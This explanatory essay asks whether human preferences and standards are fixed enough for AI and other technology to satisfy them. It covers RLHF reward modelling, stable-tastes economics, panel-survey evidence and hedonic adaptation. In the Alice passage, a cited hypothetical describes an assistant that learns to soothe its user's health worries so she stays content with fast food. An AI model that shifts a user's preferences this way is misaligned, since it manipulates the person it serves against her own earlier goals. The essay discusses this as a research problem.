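# Are human preferences fixed enough for a technology to satisfy them fully?

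## What it would mean to satisfy people fully

In economics and philosophy, a preference is a ranking, so someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, starts from such rankings to work out what a person should do. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, point out that for most of its history the field treated the rankings as static. But people's rankings do change, and this matters more in practice now that engineers train AI systems on human judgments of what is good. Such a system could in principle learn fixed preferences once and then satisfy them, but if preferences change, especially because of the system itself, it may have to keep learning them indefinitely.

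Suppose a schoolteacher asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in the spring of 2023 to write a letter to parents about a museum trip. She was delighted to get four tidy paragraphs within seconds, and sent them almost unaltered. Late in 2026 she finds her copy and would never send such a letter. The text is the same, so the change must be in her or her circumstances. Her reaction is probably common. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots became more likely over 2023 and 2024 to reject answers from models that had not changed.

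### Four terms and four kinds of change

A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, shown in their choices or stated judgments. The usual notation is A ≻ B for "A is better than B" and A ∼ B for indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, some conditions are part of what the words mean; for instance, nobody can strictly prefer A to B and also B to A. A *value* is a lasting view of what matters, such as the view that one should be honest with parents, and a single value guides many preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a list of someone's rankings leaves out much of what they care about.

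A person's *standard*, *r*, is the lowest level of quality they treat as acceptable. If *q* is the quality they perceive in a thing, the thing is acceptable when *q* ≥ *r*, and the further *q* is above *r*, the greater their *satisfaction*.

Satisfaction in this sense differs from having a preference fulfilled. The teacher can prefer letter A to letter B, receive letter A, and still throw it away because both fall below *r*. Conversely, a diner whose first choice has sold out may be fully satisfied with the second. The phrase "satisfying a preference" blurs this distinction, and people arguing about whether technology can satisfy us sometimes switch between the two meanings without noticing.

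Her change of mind about the letter could have come about in several ways. Her beliefs about it may have changed, perhaps because a parent told her that the group insurance mentioned in the third paragraph never existed. She always preferred accurate letters, and now she knows this one is inaccurate. Or her standard may have risen after three years of better drafts. The letter seems to her exactly as good as it did in 2023, so *q* is unchanged, but *r* now exceeds it. Her tastes may have shifted, so that she now likes short, dry letters and would turn down even an excellent letter in the old style. Or her values may have changed, and she now thinks that parents deserve words their child's teacher wrote herself.

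Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because each calls for a different response. A corrected letter would deal with the false belief, and a stronger model would meet the higher standard. If her taste has changed, she only needs to ask for something brief. If her values have changed, no letter from a chatbot will satisfy her, however good it is.

When she notices padding that was on the page all along, it can be unclear whether she has learned a fact or acquired a taste. In the model Dietrich and List (2010) present in *Where do preferences come from?*, a person's preferences depend on the properties of the options that are "motivationally salient", meaning roughly the ones that move the person, and preferences may change as new properties become salient. Padding that never bothered her can start to matter to her, which lowers *q* in the notation above even though the letter hasn't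 changed. Someone who sees only that she rejects the letter can't tell this from a rise in *r*, and Chen and colleagues concede that their votes can't separate a higher threshold from closer scrutiny either.

### Whether preferences change and whether anything can meet them

Whether preferences change and whether something can satisfy them are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible. So even if people's wants keep changing, it doesn't follow that nothing can satisfy them.

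Machines can already meet some fixed wants, though these are so ordinary that they rarely come up in this debate. Someone who needs twelve miles in kilometres wants the same number they would have wanted ten years ago, and any phone can give it to them. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) write mostly about tasks whose aims take shape only while people work on them, but they accept that converting units, transcribing speech and sorting records are different. Once the objective is clear, a machine can do such work with little or no further guidance.

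Fixed preferences can also be impossible to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She takes A to a dealer, who offers her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She accepts each trade and ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. Her preferences never changed, but whichever stamp she holds, she would rather have one of the others. Many philosophers consider such preferences irrational, and some dispute whether the money argument proves it, but the example only requires that a person could have them.

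Some people become easy to satisfy because their preferences change. A man wants to be a concert pianist but fails the conservatory's entrance exam. Within a year or two he comes to think that performing is vulgar and that the only musical life worth having is teaching scales to children in his home town, which is what he does, so he now wants only what he has. This pattern is called sour grapes, after Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the social theorist Jon Elster holds that people change their preferences this way unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting what they can't get.

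The pattern is a problem for anyone who measures success by satisfied preferences. Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* that if people's preferences adapt without limit, then whatever we do will satisfy them, so we can't decide what to do by trying to satisfy them. A pianist may be content because his life went well or because he gave up, and his contentment looks the same in both cases.

Pessimists about technology have the remaining combination in mind. A hi-fi enthusiast's standard, for example, might always settle two points above the quality of whatever he owned last year, on some scale of perceived sound. While his equipment improves by three points a year, he is satisfied every year by a margin of one point. When progress slows to one point a year, he becomes dissatisfied, though he owns the best equipment he has ever had. Once a system reproduces everything his ears can detect, perceived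 quality can't rise any further, but his standard still settles two points above it, so nothing anyone could build would satisfy him.

Rising standards therefore prevent a technology from satisfying people only when they rise faster than the technology improves. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), predicts that "Expectations will go up, but capabilities will go up equally quickly." If he is right, people could keep changing indefinitely and keep getting what they want. They would never reach a settled state, but it's unclear how much that would matter to them.

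### How AI systems learn what people want

Developers build a chatbot by training a language model on a very large body of text and then adjusting it using human judgments. The best-known method of adjustment is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People either rate the system's outputs singly or pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developers fit a *reward model* to these judgments to predict how people would rate the system's behaviour. They then train the system, by repeated trial and adjustment, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because people could never judge every trial.

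Going from picks to scores requires some assumption about how the two are related. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is that people choose well but noisily: the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice, in effect its score, and β sets how reliably people pick the better option. With two answers A and B this comes to

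P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))).

When β is 1, two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

This formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Comparisons alone therefore can't show what a person's standard is. If the schoolteacher's standard rose but her ranking of the letters stayed the same, her choices wouldn't show the change. But a rating such as "unacceptable" depends on her standard on the day she gives it.

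The formula also has no date in it. This is where the *fixed-preference assumption* comes in, the practice of treating a person's preferences as one unchanging function that a system can learn and then serve. Developers who pool judgments from different months treat them as the output of a single *U*. The assumption returns when they train the system, because the usual objective is to maximise the expected value of

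Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

a sum over the steps of an interaction, in which *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the system does and *R* is the reward. The state and the action have a time index and the function *R* does not. Whatever happens to the person between the first step and the fiftieth, *R* scores both by the same lights. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this unrealistic and describe it as the existing practice in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences.

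Engineers can work this way without believing that people never change. If a developer collects new judgments and retrains the system, preferences need to stay fixed only from one round to the next. That may well be good enough for slow changes in taste. It is less reassuring if the system itself causes the change, because the new judgments then come from people it has already changed.

### The thesis in dispute

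The pessimistic view, put exactly, is this: *no technology, however capable, can reach a state in which it meets people's preferences and standards and goes on meeting them, because those preferences and standards keep changing as people use it.*

The unit converter shows that this can't be true of every individual want, so it has to be a claim about people's wants as a whole. Showing that wants change isn't enough to support it, since the pianist's wants changed and he ended up easy to please. Fourati and colleagues make the more modest claim that in some tasks the target may go on evolving "without converging to a final state", which leaves open how much of life consists of such tasks.

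People who accept or reject the thesis tend to disagree about how deeply preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. They think all of these change, though they also cite research in which people across many cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions. Someone persuaded by that research could reply that a system need only learn the lasting values and work out the passing wants from them. Altman's essay is compatible with both views. He predicts that people will find "new things to want", but also that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes.

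Another disagreement is about *adaptation*, the shift in a person's standard towards what they have recently experienced. If the standard rises to match whatever people have, every improvement eventually feels ordinary. If it rises only part of the way, some of the gain lasts, and a technology that keeps improving people's circumstances leaves them more satisfied than before, even if they never call themselves fully satisfied.

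The thesis also makes a causal claim, which could be false. The schoolteacher might have come to like short letters because she got older, or because she read a thousand long ones from chatbots. Only the second would be *influence*, a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened without the system. If most change comes from age, fashion and other people, technology only has to keep up with it, but if technology causes the change, each attempt to keep up may cause more.

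Even if people agreed on all of this, they would still have to decide which changes should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice with health problems, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it fulfils one of her preferences and frustrates another, and it could not work out which to serve even from a complete record of what she wanted at each moment. In another version they describe, the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice eats her fast food and is truly content. She is satisfied by the definition given earlier, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

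## The view that basic preferences are fixed

People who think that basic preferences are fixed explain apparent changes of mind by changes in circumstances. Suppose Alice asks her assistant for healthy meals and later for fast food. On this view, she may always have wanted both good health and an easy evening, but now choose fast food because a new job with a long commute has made cooking harder.

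### Stable tastes and growing skill

The classic defence of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). They give a new reason for the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. In their view, people don't argue about tastes, just as they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men."

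Neighbours buy different things, and people buy different things at sixty than at twenty. Stigler and Becker explain this by treating purchases as ingredients, which a household combines with its own time, skill and other inputs to produce what it really cares about, such as good health or the enjoyment of music. They call these products *commodities*. In their notation the household maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is a commodity and U stays the same throughout life. Commodities have no market price because nobody sells them, but each one takes money and time to make. That cost is its *shadow price*, and it falls as people get better at making the commodity.

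Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it probably becomes. An invented example shows how this could seem to happen without any change of taste. A woman has ten free hours a week. An hour of music gives her *S* units of musical enjoyment, and an hour of anything else gives her four units of other enjoyment. Her utility is √M + √Z, where M is her total musical enjoyment and Z is her total other enjoyment. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before, so she wants some of both. Her utility is highest when she spends 10*S*/(*S* + 4) hours on music.

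| | Musical enjoyment per hour (*S*) | Time cost of one unit | Hours of music she chooses | Units she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 60 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth year | 4 | 15 minutes | 5 | 20 |

In her first year she can't follow a symphony, and two hours of music a week is enough. That gives her a utility of about 7.1, and five hours would lower it to 6.7. Listening trains her ear, and by the fifth year each hour gives her four times as much enjoyment. Five hours now gives her a utility of 8.9, against 8.5 if she had stayed at two. The formula for her utility hasn't changed, though her friends think she has developed a passion for music. She now needs fewer minutes of listening for each unit of enjoyment.

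People don't always listen to more music as they get better at appreciating it. A man who wants four units of musical enjoyment a week, and no more, would cut his listening from four hours to one once his ear had improved enough to get all four units in an hour. His friends might think he had lost interest in music. Stigler and Becker conclude that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for musical enjoyment is more elastic, meaning that the amount people want responds more strongly to the time each unit takes.

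They treat heroin as the reverse case. Each dose reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so euphoria becomes more expensive to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria is inelastic takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. They argue that advertising changes people's beliefs, right or wrong, about how much of a commodity a product will give them, whereas the economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought it created new desires.

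The schoolteacher's letter fits this view fairly well. In both 2023 and 2026, she may have wanted a letter that parents would read and trust. After three years of reading chatbot prose, she is better at judging whether a letter will do that.

### Needs that have a limit

Like the stamp collector's, the music lover's fixed tastes can never be fully satisfied, because her utility always rises with more enjoyment. Some stable tastes are even harder to satisfy, because people can satisfy them only at one another's expense. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which they point out is scarce, so one person's gain generally means a loss for others. When some people take up a new fashion, the rest have to spend more just to keep their place. A technology that made everyone's clothes better would not satisfy this desire.

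To answer the pessimist, the believer in fixed preferences also needs some basic wants to have a limit. Epicurus made this claim long before economics existed. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, he divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and counts only some of the natural ones as necessary, either for happiness, for bodily comfort or for staying alive. He thinks that once hunger has gone, plain food gives as much pleasure as an expensive diet. In *Principal Doctrines*, he adds that bodily pleasure then stops growing and only varies, and that natural wealth has bounds and is easy to get, while "the wealth of vain fancies recedes to an infinite distance." He would probably have counted the hi-fi enthusiast's longing among the vain fancies and advised him to get rid of it through philosophy instead of looking for a better loudspeaker.

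In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes similarly distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above other people. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. In the notation used earlier, the standard *r* stays fixed for an absolute need, but for a relative need it rises whenever other people's *q* does. Keynes predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. By then absolute needs might be met, and people could share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

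Keynes's hundred years end in 2030, and the fifteen-hour week hasn't arrived. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that, which Keynes did not foresee. If that fully explains why hours are still long, his claim about needs could still be right, because many people never received the income that was supposed to meet those needs. But well-paid people often work long hours too. Keynes counted absolute needs as met when people prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes, so these people are evidence against his claim unless they are working for status, and we can't tell from their hours whether they are.

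### What happens when surveys ask the same people again

Sociologists can look for stability more directly by asking the same person the same question several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed answers to 183 questions about matters such as politics, religion, family and trust. The answers came from the General Social Survey, which interviewed samples of American adults three times over four years, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014.

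People often give different answers in different interviews, so the difficulty is to separate lasting changes from passing ones. Suppose someone gives a new answer in the second interview. If she has really changed her mind, that answer is the best guide to her third. If she has a settled view and only wavered, her first answer is just as good a guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer as

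α + β(φ · second answer + (1 − φ) · first answer).

Here β measures how predictable the answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means changes don't last, and a φ near 1 means they do. For most questions φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first interview and the second. If all 257 had been wavering, about half of them, 129 people, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. The share was also below 1% on most of the 183 questions, and it was not above 5% on any of them.

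In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then used a stricter method that draws on all three answers and treats each panel separately. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of 536 cases, and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Lasting change fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, keep a gun at home, or go to bars. All three are about habits and possessions.

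Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years and found lasting individual trends on 297 of 428 questions. The trends were small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) puts the average in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the 53rd percentile.

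Edelmann and colleagues also compared the size of such change with the differences that already existed between people. They used 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and excluded random wavering. Change within people made up 9.4% of the remaining variation for the median question and 26% for the most changeable one. This share usually grew when they followed the same question for longer, so slow changes add up.

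The questions whose answers change most tend to concern particular leaders or parties, people's current finances, and satisfaction with life. Kiley and Vaisey got their highest φ for confidence in the executive branch of the US government, in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews. The question was worded the same way but now referred to a different president. Someone who believes in fixed preferences would expect this pattern, in which opinions about circumstances change and views on religion or gender roles hardly change at all.

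Other results fit that view less well. Adults' answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged thirty or younger were still changing their views. And even if every adult's views were fixed, a society's views could change as generations replace one another. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. A system that had learned one generation's views perfectly would still have to learn the next generation's.

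Kanwal and Tran cite psychological research on shared values that draws on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and they describe these values as "relatively persistent across societies and cultures." This gives the fixed view only limited support, because two people can share the same values but rank them in opposite orders, and one person could reverse their ranking over a lifetime without adding any new values.

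The survey questions were about attitudes and habits, and hardly any were about how good a letter or a loudspeaker has to be for people to find it acceptable. Kiley and Vaisey's φ also can't capture a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs it. Vaisey and Kiley's later method allows for such shifts, and a model without them fitted 83% of their cases acceptably. So there is good evidence that values are stable, at least over a few years of adult life, but little evidence on whether people's standards stay the same.

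### Whether any behaviour could refute it

Critics object that the theory of stable tastes can explain anything. Solving the music lover's formula for her skill gives *S* = 4*t*/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the number of hours she listens. If she listens for five hours, her skill must be 4. If she drops to one hour next year, her skill must have fallen to 0.44. Any number of hours between zero and ten corresponds to some level of skill, so a defender who works out the skill from the hours can never be wrong.

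Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any account of what someone wants. They consider a machine that infers people's goals by watching them, and make its task as easy as possible by supposing that it can already predict everything a person will do. The machine then has to split this behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a *planner* (how the person gets from wants to actions, biases included). They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them.

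The schoolteacher keeps the short letters and deletes the long ones, and several different accounts of what she wants predict this perfectly. She may want good letters and be fairly sensible about choosing them. She may want nothing and simply act this way. She may want, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Or she may love long letters and choose wrongly every time.

Choosing the simplest story probably wouldn't pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a story's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure the absurd stories are very simple, because a programmer can construct each of them from the behaviour itself in a few steps. The sensible story probably needs a longer program because it includes details about human biases. They argue for this last point without proving it, but they do prove that the sensible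 story is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in reverse. Their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention that their framework can treat a person's whole history as part of her present situation. In that case, a teacher who switched in March from preferring long letters to preferring short ones behaves exactly like a teacher with one permanent taste, for long letters before March and short ones after. Asking her doesn't settle which she is, because her reply is more behaviour, and people's judgments of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone. Stigler and Becker's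 assumption is that people use their time, money and skill efficiently.

Stigler and Becker anticipated part of this objection. They grant that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They object that "tastes changed" can also explain anything, and that economists who say it usually stop looking for other causes. Explanations based on prices and incomes have to obey rules, for instance that people buy less of a thing when it costs more. The hidden skill has to obey rules too, because it comes from past listening and education. This seems a good reply when a defender states the rule for skill before looking at the behaviour, but it doesn't help one who works out the skill afterwards.

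### Tests that could tell the difference

The simplest test is to measure the skill separately. Researchers could check every year whether the music lover recognises a theme when it returns in a different key. If her listening rises from two hours to five and her score doesn't change, greater skill can't be the reason.

Stigler and Becker propose testing their theory by estimating how elastic people's demand for music is, meaning how much it falls when tickets or recordings become more expensive. The theory predicts that people whose listening grows with exposure have elastic demand, so a tax on concerts would cut their concert-going sharply. It also predicts that a tax on heroin would hardly change how much addicts use. If people with inelastic demand listened more and more as they learned to appreciate music, that would count against the theory.

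Stigler and Becker expect a lasting change in the world to affect young people more than old people, because the young have longer to benefit from learning new skills and fewer old skills to lose. But we would expect the same if young people's tastes were simply easier to change, so the survey results for people under thirty fit both accounts. A better test would compare people of the same age who differ in how long they expect to stay in a new country, such as two thirty-year-olds who move to Japan, one for a year and one for good. On Stigler and Becker's account, the permanent migrant should put much more effort into learning to enjoy Japanese theatre. If the two come to love it equally, skill and incentives don't fully explain their tastes.

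Changed knowledge can also look like changed taste. *Preference Discovery* gives the example of a woman who believes she dislikes celeriac, tries it, and finds that she likes it. She may have had the taste all along, though some would say she formed it by eating celeriac. If she already had it, she should regard her earlier refusals as mistakes, but if her taste changed, refusing was right for her at the time. Advertising allows a cleaner experiment, in which buyers learn that an advertised claim was false. Demand should fall back if the advertising only changed their beliefs, but some of the added demand should remain if it created desires.

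Researchers could treat the schoolteacher's letter in the same way. They could spend ten minutes teaching people who have never used a chatbot to spot padding and invented details, then show them the letter from 2023. If these beginners reject it as often as people with three years' experience do, knowledge explains the difference. If they notice the padding and don't mind it, the experienced readers must differ in their tastes or standards. A result in between would be hard to interpret, because the lesson might make people mind padding. On Dietrich and List's model, that would be a change of preference.

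## The view that standards rise with what people get used to

If the beginners in that test accept the padded letter and the experienced readers reject it, the experienced readers may have got used to better letters. Many psychologists think this happens with nearly everything people enjoy. On their account, the schoolteacher's standard rose because her letters got better, and it will rise again if they improve further.

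The argument's two premises are that satisfaction depends on the gap between a thing's quality and a person's standard, and that the standard adapts to what the person is used to. So if the quality stays the same for long enough, the gap closes and the thing comes to feel ordinary. The argument applies however good the thing is, even to a flawless chatbot.

### From Hobbes to the hedonic treadmill

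The idea that people can't be fully satisfied is older than the argument that their standards rise with what they get used to. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that life has a final aim that would leave the mind content, and he described happiness as constant movement from one desire to the next. But he explained this largely by insecurity, arguing that people keep seeking power because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the good life they have. A technology that made everyone permanently safe and comfortable might remove that insecurity, but people would still get used to safety and comfort.

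The idea that standards rise with what people get used to comes from research on perception. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace it to the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed in 1948 that people judge a stimulus against an *adaptation level*, or what seems neutral to them. He defined this level as a weighted geometric mean of their past stimuli. Suppose a woman has lifted weights of 100 and 400 grams, and each lift counts equally. Her neutral weight is √(100 × 400) = 200 grams, so a 300-gram parcel feels heavy. If she then lifts 1,600 grams, her neutral weight rises to 400 grams, the cube root of 100 × 400 × 1,600, and the same parcel feels light.

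In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to happiness. They argued that a pay rise pleases people only until their neutral point rises to match it, so people need a constant stream of new pleasures to stay satisfied. They called this the *hedonic treadmill*. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because someone with a low neutral point finds almost everything pleasant. The only escape they saw was to stop judging things as good or bad.

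They also thought people compare what they have with other parts of their lives, and especially with what other people have. A raise can still disappoint someone whose colleagues earn more.

### What the formula predicts

Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, use that term for any reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances. Their rule for how the standard moves is short. In the notation used earlier, it is

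*s* = *q* − *r*

next period's *r* = *r* + *k*(*q* − *r*),

where *s* is satisfaction and *k* is the share of the gap that closes in each period. If *k* is 0, the standard never moves. If *k* is 1, the standard is always whatever the person had last time.

Suppose that *k* = 0.2 and that quality and the standard both start at zero. If quality then jumps to 10 and stays there, satisfaction is 10 in the first period. The standard rises by a fifth of the gap, which is 2, so satisfaction falls to 8 in the second period. It keeps falling by a fifth each period, and about half of it is gone after three declines.

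Now suppose quality rises by 1 in every period instead. Satisfaction still loses a fifth each time, but it also gains 1. It climbs and levels off at 1/0.2 = 5, where the loss equals the gain.

| Period | Satisfaction after a single gain of 10 | Satisfaction with a gain of 1 every period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
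| 20 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

In the long run, satisfaction therefore depends on how fast quality is improving, not how high it is. Someone whose equipment has a quality of 100 and improves by 1 a period has a satisfaction of 5, while someone whose equipment has a quality of 20 but improves by 2 has a satisfaction of 10. If progress halves, satisfaction eventually halves too, even though the equipment is better than ever. Altman's forecast that expectations and capabilities will rise at the same rate describes the steady case, in which people stay satisfied only while progress continues.

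If Helson was right to use a geometric mean, steady satisfaction is harder to maintain than the table suggests. A geometric mean is an ordinary average of logarithms, so *q* should be the logarithm of quality. A gain of 1 in *q* every period then means that quality rises by a constant percentage, so each increase has to be larger than the one before.

On this view, a loss hurts as much as an equal gain pleases. If someone gains 10, gets completely used to it and then loses it, their satisfaction drops to −10 and climbs back to zero as they adjust. Over all periods, the gain added 50 units of satisfaction and the loss takes away 50. So people could badly miss a technology they had stopped noticing.

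Even complete adaptation doesn't make anyone dissatisfied by itself. After a single gain, *s* falls towards zero but never below it, so the quality always meets the standard. The hi-fi enthusiast described earlier ended up dissatisfied only because his standard settled two points above what he had, which the formula doesn't produce. Complete adaptation explains why a finished technology would stop delighting people, but doesn't by itself explain why they would find it unacceptable.

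Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*. They argue that users get used to new capabilities so quickly that satisfaction grows only logarithmically and increasingly lags behind technical progress. Their proposal is theoretical, and it is milder than the treadmill because satisfaction keeps rising, however slowly.

The formula also counts an outstanding experience as just one more item in an average. The psychologist Allen Parducci thought that people also notice where a thing falls between the worst and the best they have known. Suppose a man has eaten dinners that rate between 20 and 70, and tonight's rates 60. It is four-fifths of the way up his range. If he had once had a dinner that rated 100, tonight's would be only halfway up. That one dinner would hardly change his average over hundreds of dinners, so on Parducci's account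 a single much better experience can lower later satisfaction by more than the formula predicts.

### Why a mind might work this way

Rayo and Becker (2005) suggest in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007, that losing the pleasure of what we gain may be useful. Rayo and Becker, who also defended stable tastes with Stigler, treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options. They argue that it measures better if it adjusts to the range of options at hand, as the pupil of an eye adjusts to the light.

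They assume that a brain can produce only so much happiness or unhappiness, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't feel a difference of less than half a point. If the scale has to cover every harvest from nothing to 1,000 fruits, a tree with 40 fruits gives her only 0.2 points more happiness than a tree with 20, and she may well pick the wrong one. If the scale covers 0 to 50 fruits, the difference is four points and she picks the right one. But when she moves to a valley where trees carry 900 fruits or more, the scale has to shift upward, or every tree will feel equally good.

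In their model, the most useful scale makes the forager as happy as she can be if her harvest reaches a benchmark and as unhappy as she can be if it doesn't. The benchmark is the harvest she could expect if she chose as well as possible, so it depends on whatever helps predict that harvest. If conditions carry over from one day to the next, apart from random changes, the best predictor is yesterday's harvest, and she is happy only when she beats it. This is the formula with *k* = 1. If conditions depend on many earlier days, the best benchmark is a weighted average of past harvests, which changes more slowly.

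The same reasoning explains why people compare themselves with their neighbours. When a drought hits everyone, the forager can use her neighbours' harvests to help judge whether she chose badly or was only unlucky. If her neighbours become permanently richer, she is likely to be less happy at first, but her benchmark then adjusts to this too. As a result, a neighbour who has always been richer bothers her less than one who has just overtaken her.

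Rayo and Becker argue that, given the two limits, a moving standard would have been useful in the conditions early humans lived in. Natural selection could have produced it for that reason, though their model can't establish that it did. The model also gives a modern person no reason to welcome the result. Someone choosing between two loudspeakers can hear which is better without feeling let down by last year's.

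Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to look for a benefit of rising standards. Simple programs moved around a grid of squares and learned by trial and error which moves led to food. Standard learners received one point whenever they were on the food square. Others received the same reward minus a fixed *aspiration level*, or minus what they had learned to expect from that move. Of these two standards, only the expectation changes with experience.

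On a grid of 49 squares where the food stayed in one place, standard learners collected an average of 1,322 points in 2,500 steps, and learners with a fixed aspiration collected 2,097. The aspiration was 0.9, so every empty square counted as a disappointment and these learners moved on to squares they hadn't tried. Learners with only adapting expectations collected 1,447 points, not much more than the standard learners.

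Adaptation mattered more when the food moved to a new corner every 1,250 steps:

| Learner | Average points in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Standard | 840 |
| Adapting expectations | 1,483 |
| Fixed aspiration | 2,669 |
| Both | 2,846 |

Standard learners came to value the old food square so highly that they stayed there long after the food had gone. Learners with adapting expectations got very little reward from food they already expected, so they had less to unlearn. This supports the idea that getting used to things is useful in a changing world, but most of the benefit came from a high fixed aspiration rather than from a standard that follows experience. The learners also explored largely at random, and better explorers might have needed less help.

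Dubey and colleagues treat the adjusted reward as a learner's happiness. By this measure, the learners that collected the most food tended to experience a moderate amount of unhappiness. Aspirations that were too high harmed both happiness and performance. On a larger grid, some learners with a fixed aspiration began taking long detours to the food, because reaching it sent them back to squares they had come to value very negatively. Lowering the aspiration by a tenth halfway through their lives improved their scores.

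### How completely people adapt

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study in which Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 29 accident victims with paralysis and 22 other people. The winners weren't significantly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims rated their happiness above the midpoint of the scale. The study is weaker evidence that people adapt to anything than it seemed, because, as Luhmann and Intelisano point out, the accident victims were much less happy than the comparison group, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With groups this small, the study could also easily have missed a real benefit of winning, and nobody had measured anyone's happiness before the win or the accident.

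By contrast, the much later *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that winners of large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched controls for over a decade, with no sign that the difference was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Perhaps moods adapt more fully than people's judgments of their lives, or perhaps money had little effect on moods to begin with.

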